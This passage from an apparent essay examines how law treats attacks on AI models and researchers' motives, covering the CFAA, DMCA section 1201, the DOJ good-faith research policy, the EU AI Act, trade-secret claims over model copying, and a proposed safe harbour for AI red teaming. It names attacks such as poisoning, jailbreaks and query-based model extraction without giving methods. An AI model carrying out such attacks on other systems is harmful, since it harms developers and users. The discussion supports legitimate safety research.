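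Motive becomes more important once somebody has broken the law. Under the CFAA, a first offence of obtaining information normally carries up to one year in prison, but up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, makes a similar distinction. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a violation can lead to a civil lawsuit whatever the motive, but can also bring criminal liability if it is wilful and for commercial or financial gain. Someone who copied a model to sell it would therefore face more legal risk than someone who copied it out of curiosity.

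### Good-faith research

Prosecutors can also consider motive when deciding whether to bring charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, requires the person to access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, to try to avoid harming anyone, and to use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

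Only the first part is mainly about motive, and the word "solely" sets a strict standard. Many of the people Inie's group interviewed were attacking models partly for fun or in the hope of getting a job. A strict reading of the policy wouldn't protect them, even if they harmed nobody and reported everything. A more sensible reading would allow mixed motives as long as none of them required misusing the flaw. The department also warned that finding flaws in order to extort an owner isn't good faith, even if the person claims it is.

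The policy also covers only security flaws, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot that writes hate speech has one. It guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue. Longpre and colleagues mention that OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking because of how the newspaper had tested the company's model for a copyright lawsuit. Gathering evidence for a lawsuit is neither malicious nor research to promote security.

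Researchers have also sought an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA for research into bias and similar problems in generative AI. The US Copyright Office, which considers new exemptions every three years, recommended against it in October 2024. The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts and platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would therefore have done little for a researcher whose account a developer had suspended, even if everyone agreed that her motives were good.

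### Owners' duties and lawsuits between competitors

Once it applies, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention attackers' motives, which fits the argument that defenders can ignore them. But it requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and an owner can hardly assess the risk of an attack without considering who would want to make it.

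Companies that copy each other's models are more likely to face trade-secret claims. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a competitor may work out a secret by reverse engineering but may not obtain it by misrepresentation. A developer accusing a copier would therefore have a stronger case if it stressed the copier's use of false accounts rather than its wish to compete, which is legal. The developer would also have to show that the copier had obtained a secret, which could be hard because the model answers any paying customer. If the developer won, the court could award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount for wilful and malicious conduct, so motive could affect the size of the award.

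Sabotage doesn't involve taking a secret, but it can fall under Germany's law against unfair competition, which forbids deliberately obstructing a competitor. That law could apply to a rival that wrecked the shop's recommendations to win its customers, but not to a student who did the same thing, since he doesn't compete with the shop. The student might still be liable under other laws.

### Safe harbours

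A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to make two such promises to researchers who test their released models. The legal promise is not to sue the researchers under the CFAA, the DMCA or the company's own terms of service. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal and restore any account suspended by mistake.

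In return, researchers would test only systems they had permission to test, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. These rules are about conduct, so a researcher who hopes to become famous could qualify as easily as one who only wants to make models safer.

Longpre and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image model reproduced existing work. Most of the evidence is anonymous and comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protection they propose. But they note that these discussions left out people who were too worried to do such research, so the problem could be larger than it looks.

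Several developers already had safe harbours in 2024, but these mainly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That is a poor arrangement when the research embarrasses the company, which then has an interest in finding bad faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though what it covered remained somewhat unclear.

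OpenAI's more recent bounties only partly fill the gap. The public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the biology bounty is open only to applicants OpenAI accepts. Longpre and colleagues had warned that when a company chooses which researchers take part, it can favour those who share its values. They would rather have universities or other independent bodies approve researchers and give them traceable access.

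The obvious objection is that bad actors would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the claim alone wouldn't protect them, because an investigator could check afterwards whether they had followed the rules. A thief who sold customers' data, for example, would get no protection. This answer is convincing for the legal promise, since a company that discovers the truth later can still sue.

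It is less convincing for the technical promise, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the queries are still arriving. Someone posing as a researcher to copy a model might need only a few thousand answers, and might already have trained their own model on them by the time the company found out and could sue. Longpre and colleagues recognise that the main difficulty is telling researchers from malicious users without putting much burden on developers, which is one reason they suggest independent approval in advance.

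A limit on queries would also help, since a researcher can often demonstrate a flaw with a few hundred. But some honest projects, such as the one by Carlini's group, need as many queries as copying a model does. Such projects would need approval from the model's owner or an independent reviewer, even under a generous safe harbour.
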